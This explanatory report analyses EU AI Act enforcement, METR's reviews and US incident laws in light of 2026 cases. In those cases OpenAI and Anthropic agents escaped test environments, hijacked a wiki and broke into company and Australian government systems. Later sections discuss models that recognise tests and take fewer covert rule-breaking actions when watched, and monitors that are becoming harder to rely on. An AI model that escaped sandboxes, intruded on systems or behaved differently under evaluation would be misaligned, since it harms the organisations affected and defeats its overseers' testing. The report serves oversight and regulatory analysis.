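According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and can use its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

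### Who received the August requests

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed that number on 1 September without naming the companies, and a spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

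Other accounts describe a smaller group. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, reports security questions for selected developers of the most advanced models and separate copyright questions for more than 30 companies. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

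These reports are compatible if more than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training content, and a smaller number of them also had to answer questions about security. The Commission has not disclosed how many companies were in the smaller group. It is also unclear whether those companies received one letter or two.

The security questions covered three subjects:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
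- what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

Virkkunen later added that the AI Office wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A written answer could be useful evidence later. If a developer replied that its test environments were secure but its own incident reports showed otherwise, the Commission could fine it for a misleading answer without evaluating a model.

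The letters' title, "Simple request for information", is easy to misread because under the DSA a platform can ignore a simple request without risking a fine. In 2024 the Commission sent Microsoft a simple request about generative AI in Bing, then a binding one two months later, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request.

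### Why the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic

The questions concerned the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and a similar case, which Anthropic disclosed the same month. Anthropic said its models had got out of their test environment and entered the systems of three organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that by 31 July the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies.

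Researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament urged the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report their own incidents.

On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both companies had received requests from the AI Office. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that dates the requests to October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

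These requests may not have been separate from those in August, because Virkkunen described both in similar terms. But she had also said that the August requests left out some developers already in close dialogue with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, so the AI Office may have skipped them in August and written to them in October when the dialogue fell short.

Reports of the October requests name only these two companies, although Google disclosed in September that one of its models had entered three companies' systems during a test. The AI Office may have been satisfied with what Google told it, or may have questioned Google without anyone reporting it.

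### Whether the Act covers a model under internal testing

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act has an exemption for research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the disagreement about how much that exemption covers.

The Commission told Soares that a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The wording of the Act gives this view some support. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the law did not apply to models before release. In practice, developers test a model's most dangerous abilities before they release it, so a law that applied only from release would miss some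 of the most serious accidents.

The opposing argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. He thinks experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office may do about an unreleased model.

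Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial that someone deliberately conducts outside a laboratory to collect data. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even if the model breaks into a real company.

The outcome may depend on whether the developer later releases the model. Suppose a company already sells Model A and is testing Model B, which escapes in July. If the company releases Model B in September, the AI Office can then ask how the company assessed the risks during development and what it did about the escape. If the company never releases Model B, the exemption is a much stronger defence. The AI Office could still ask whether the security and risk procedures for Model A were adequate, but it would be investigating the accident indirectly.

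*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it.

The developers could also object that the July incidents took place before Article 101, which provides for fines, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission could answer that the duties had applied for a year. Its case would be stronger if it could show that a developer's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date.

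Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest measures may achieve little here, because nobody can withdraw or recall a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators could clarify what safeguards they may require, such as restricting models' internet access until developers have solved the safety problems. Regulators would find it hard to check compliance with such a rule without some access to the developer's test environments.

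### Incident reports and the code of practice

A missing incident report is easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, because the Commission can check its own files to see whether it received one, as the Garante could with OpenAI's data breach notification in Italy. The Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Soares says the AI Act required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI might reply that the exemption for testing applied, or that the incident was not serious enough to require a report.

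OpenAI reported the incident on the German wiki, but a Commission spokesman would not say when it had done so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and this one happened in the spring.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, makes that vague phrase more precise. A developer that signs must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI has signed the code but argued that neither it nor the AI community had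 a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend.

That excuse is weak for a breach of another company's systems, which the code clearly covers. It is stronger for the wiki, since agents that fill an abandoned website with posts may cause no measurable harm. But a regulator can still learn from such an incident that a developer has lost track of its agents, so the code would be more useful if it also required developers to report escapes that did no damage.

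Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the code too, while Meta is the best-known developer that has not. Companies that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic still received questions in October, and signing may have made them easier to question, because they committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and the AI Office can ask for those reassessments.

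### Access to the model and its weights

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. The table compares them, and the Act itself, with the DSA:

| Subject | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms | Up to source code, model weights and everything employees can access |
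| Check on outside experts | Contracts with the company in the preceding 24 months | Contracts with any AI developer over at least 12 months, and other ties |
| Interim measures | After proceedings open | Before proceedings open |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Maximum fine for breaking the law | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
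| Maximum fine for misleading information | 1% of income or turnover | Same as for breaking the law |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of daily income or turnover | None in Article 101 |

A model's weights are the numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. An official can learn very little from reading them, since there may be billions. The wider access is valuable mainly because it allows better experiments.

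Suppose officials want to know how often a model tries to escape from a test environment. If they use the same interface as customers, they can test only the released version, with the developer's filters in place. With an employee's level of access, they could take the version that escaped, run it 1,000 times in a copy of the original environment, and count the attempts. The regulation also lets them inspect and modify the state of the system while it runs. They could stop the model just before an attempt, remove a sentence suggesting that it was in a test, and see whether it still tried to escape.

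Models are easier to investigate than TikTok's feed in one respect, because a saved version of a model stays the same and both officials and the developer can repeat an experiment on it a year later. But they can do this only if the developer has kept that version, and Articles 91 to 93 don't include the retention orders that the Commission used against X.

The Commission can also require a developer to disable any logging of what officials do with the model, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. The DSA's procedural rules appear to contain no similar power. Officials investigating TikTok refused to describe their tests so that platforms could not game them. An AI developer that saw the AI Office's questions could likewise game them by training its next model to answer them well without making the model safer.

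Switching off the logs, however, would make it harder for developers to notice when someone is misusing or stealing a model, and the AI Office has been asking these same companies how they prevent theft. An unmonitored connection to the weights would appeal to a spy. The logs would also help settle a dispute about what the officials did. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission to keep its own record, but a careful developer would ask for one before the evaluation began.

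### Outside experts and the right to reply

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources, or has contracts, with the developer under investigation or any other developer. This check is broader than the one under the DSA but can cover a shorter period. The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so they do not automatically disqualify an expert.

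A strict ban might leave few people to appoint. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as very small, and someone who tests models for a living may well have worked for a developer recently. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly and can also keep a list of experts who have answered a public call.

A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. X's complaint about David Chavalarias in Paris would probably fail this test because, although he had campaigned against the platform, X did not accuse him of having a financial interest.

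The developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, a week more than a platform gets under the DSA, and can ask for an extension. Its answer can be up to 50 pages long, with evidence attached. That may be too short to dispute the design of dozens of experiments, and the developer's lawyers will probably move much of the technical argument into the annexes.

The rules on seeing the evidence closely resemble those that led to X's complaint about the evidence room. Normally, only the developer's outside advisers, who may include economists and technical experts, can read the full file. They have one week to ask the Commission to release more to their client. If they join the developer or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation ends, they must inform the Commission.

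Technical experts are particularly important here because a lawyer cannot judge whether 30 escape attempts in 1,000 runs mean anything. But the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, cannot see the unredacted file. The Commission could reduce this problem by describing its experiments fully in the preliminary findings, though this would reveal its methods.

### Interim measures before a case opens

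The Commission can order interim measures against a developer before it opens proceedings, including to keep a model off the market. As under the DSA, it needs a prima facie finding of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, though the damage need not be irreparable. The damage can be to health, safety or other public interests, whereas the DSA's test concerns a platform's users. This helps the Commission because the organisations that the escaped models entered were not necessarily customers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

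Such an order could have been useful if a developer had planned to release a model a week after it escaped. The DSA requires interim measures to have an end date, but the new regulation does not mention one, so a developer could reasonably argue that an open-ended order is disproportionate.

It could also challenge the regulation's legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it make detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither those articles nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. A court might therefore find that the Commission had used rules meant only to organise its existing powers to give itself a new one. This objection is serious enough that the Commission may prefer to use Article 93 or negotiate, at least until it has a very clear case.

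### The maximum fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The same ceiling applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a required measure. Article 101 does not contain the lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph gives for obstruction. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

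A platform that hides evidence under the DSA risks a 1% fine for hiding it, compared with 6% for the breach it might prove. An AI developer risks 3% for either, so it has less to gain from withholding documents. But Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties, although the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. The Commission therefore cannot use them to increase pressure on a developer that has decided to accept a fine for refusing access.

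The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or is repeated, the period starts on the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission would therefore still have time to impose a fine over the July incidents even if it first spent a year or two arguing about access.

### The staff available

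The unit that uses these powers had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office. The two counts probably overlap. The unit had more than 30 companies to question, which left roughly one person for each, even if nobody was set aside to evaluate models.

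A report by Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also call on the Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's members can help design an evaluation, but they work part-time for the EU and most have university jobs.

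A team of this size can handle reading answers from 30 companies if most of the answers are in order. An evaluation with employee-level access is much more work, and officials needed two and a half years to build the tools for the TikTok investigation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs more resources, technical expertise and political backing to use them immediately.

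Voluntary access could save some of that work. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the US radio station KFGO. Anthropic later offered access to its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. A developer that offers access can also set conditions, such as which version officials may test. Since August the Commission has been able to set those conditions itself, but it does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92.

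### The prospect of formal proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", as Stanciuc recounts.

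If the Commission opens the cases in December, it will have done so about two months after the October requests, much as it did with X in 2023. It then took nearly seven months to send X preliminary findings and another 17 to impose a fine. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2028, and by then both companies will probably have replaced the models that escaped.

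## How outsiders have checked AI developers' safety claims in 2026

The AI Office can demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, but it does not appear to have used this power. METR, an outside evaluator, has obtained nearly the same access from Anthropic by agreement. METR's reviews are the best available guide to what evidence an enforcer could expect from a leading developer, and what the developer might want to keep secret.

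### METR's October review

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the risks of its own models, much as a large platform must write a risk assessment under the DSA. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

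Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by claiming, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

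The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low risk rating based on limited capabilities may become outdated as soon as a more capable model arrives.

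The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an example of something a monitor missed could help others evade that monitor. But an enforcer should ask for the internal version, because the public one gave too favourable an impression.

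### More access and more redactions

METR had already found mistakes in the evidence for an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, for example, one such error would change the result by five percentage points.

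METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An enforcer in the same position could find the company's risk assessment inadequate even if the model was safe, much as the European Commission could fine Temu without proving that its recommender system made the risk worse.

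METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied from one review to the next:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview, 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October | Misalignment | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it |
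| 5 November | Automated research | Internal version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

In the September review, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran few tests of its own. In October, six METR staff began to receive nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

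In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said, with less confidence than before, that they had not. SiliconANGLE's account suggests that the threshold is AI progress at twice its pace before AI began to speed it up.

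The public can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the question.

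Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because METR was assessing the danger of faster research, and a method that speeds up Anthropic's research could also speed up its competitors'. But the argument only justifies keeping the evidence from the public, not from an authority that has to protect business secrets. The judge in the Trivago case closed the courtroom while experts discussed the algorithm, and still published a judgment that explained how it worked.

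Developers can also reasonably worry that outside access makes a model easier to steal. Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware and office space, which should reduce the need to copy anything onto outside computers. A regulator could accept the same arrangement if it could keep its own notes and test results.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared outside evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison on the grounds that the evaluator METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues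 that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it is not biased toward the company. But METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's review while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. If an enforcer relied on METR's findings, critics could object that METR was too close to Anthropic. X made the opposite objection in Paris, where it said an expert was too hostile.

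An outside request for records can still lead a company to find what it has missed. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

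The first search had therefore missed one of the four incidents now known. An investigator who asks for "all incidents" will receive only those the company has found. It is better to ask how the company searched, which records it left out and how often its search misses a known case. Investigators could estimate the miss rate by hiding 100 invented break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

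According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk report itself disclosed another oversight, a gap left by one of Anthropic's classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but earlier assurances about those safeguards had relied on incomplete information.

### Incident reports in California and New York

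METR depends on an agreement with the developer, but California and New York have made some disclosures compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

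| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

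California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to report an incident, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, whereas the AI Office can fine a company up to 3%. California's penalty is unlikely to deter a large developer, although a public lawsuit might.

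SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator therefore knows that the redacted text exists and can try to obtain it with a legal demand. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on the anonymised summaries that the state must publish each year from 2027.

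The law's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident" has four categories. The first is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The second is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the fourth is injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights. A developer could plausibly argue that a break-in that hurt nobody is outside all four.

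Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. The company also shared a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. These positions can be consistent if the federal rules are at least as strict, but Mowshowitz doubts that the draft was clearly better than no federal law.

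### The late notice about Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching healthcare costs entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without a password. In all it reached four government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which gives most of these dates:

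| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
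| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent was only five paragraphs long. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, although it is sensible to check the facts before alarming a government.

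OpenAI took roughly eight weeks of the 84 days before the notice to detect the intrusion. The deadlines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have shortened that period, because they start only when the developer knows about an incident. They could have shortened the following three or four weeks, but only if the law had covered a break-in that injured nobody. Australian officials then took another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, so a faster notice would have helped only if someone was ready to act on it.

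The delay matters because OpenAI and Albanese disagree about what the agent did. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that forensic investigators were still examining that allegation and that OpenAI had not confirmed it in its published account. Neither side had found evidence that the agent reached personal records.

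To resolve the dispute, investigators would compare OpenAI's transcript of the agent's commands with the server's records. If the server deletes its access logs after 60 days, the logs for 18 June would have disappeared on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Investigators could still look for the files themselves, but someone might have changed or removed them by then. Investigators would therefore have to rely heavily on the transcript, which belongs to the company under investigation.

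An investigator could reduce this dependence by ordering the developer, as soon as an incident becomes known, to preserve the transcript, the exact model version and its settings. The owner of the affected system needs early warning to preserve its own records. A deadline for telling a regulator gives the owner this warning only if the regulator or the developer must also tell the owner.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

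A government can also act before it publishes any evidence. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company had to obtain a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them. The restriction covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

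The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters about chip exports to China, but they usually concern particular customers, and no earlier order had covered every foreigner in the world.

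Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company called these weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a broader concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows how serious the danger was or why it required a worldwide ban.

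Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the controls and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The government allowed a limited release to trusted partners in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

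The reasons for lifting the order are also unclear. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. So other developers could not learn from the case what they needed to fix.

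The best argument for this power is speed. If a model could help an enemy build a weapon, even the five working days that the European Commission gave Meta to reopen WhatsApp might be too long. Secrecy can also be justified, because details of how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers. But the government could have published how dangerous the results were, and whether it had tried the method on competitors' models, without revealing the method itself. That comparison would have tested Anthropic's claim that the weakness was common.

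Without such a finding, it is hard to tell whether the Commerce Department was responding to a particular danger or targeting Anthropic. Just Security notes that some observers suspected targeting, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. DW reports that the government later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This weakens the suspicion, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

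### Models that recognise a test

Even when an agency publishes its test results, they may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar problem. Their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

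*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones may well do better.

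Recognising a test is a problem when it changes how a model behaves, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it can. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. The experiments varied this awareness, so the result is more than a correlation.

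Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests and follows the rule in those, so testers see it break the rule in only 1% of tests. The developer then releases a version that behaves no better in real use but recognises 96% of tests. The measured rate falls to 0.2%, and the developer can truthfully report an 80% improvement.

Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to PulseAugur, METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. A model can also behave worse when it wrongly believes it is being tested. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

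Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back, as Mowshowitz recounts. The original explanation has some merit, since the model's task was to attack a simulated target. An investigator could test it by placing the same model in a copy of the environment, adding increasingly clear signs that the target is real, and recording when the model stops. If the model continued after recognising that the target was a real company, the error would be a much weaker excuse.

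Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can search it for signs that the model has recognised a test. Developers also monitor this text, often by having another AI model check it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If a model's written reasoning stops mentioning tests, investigators can't assume that the model no longer recognises them.

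Records of real use are a useful check because they show what the model did outside a test. Investigators could take 1,000 real tasks, remove personal details and have the model repeat them in an isolated copy of the original environment. If the model broke rules much less often than it had in the records, it might have detected that the environment was a copy. But these records contain customers' private data, so a developer would have good reason to let investigators examine them only on its own premises.

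Outside checks can also lag behind new versions. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's July models in November, after the company had submitted Mythos 5.1 for testing. Investigators could run the same tests on the old and new versions, but they would also need tests the developer had never seen and so could not have trained the model to pass.
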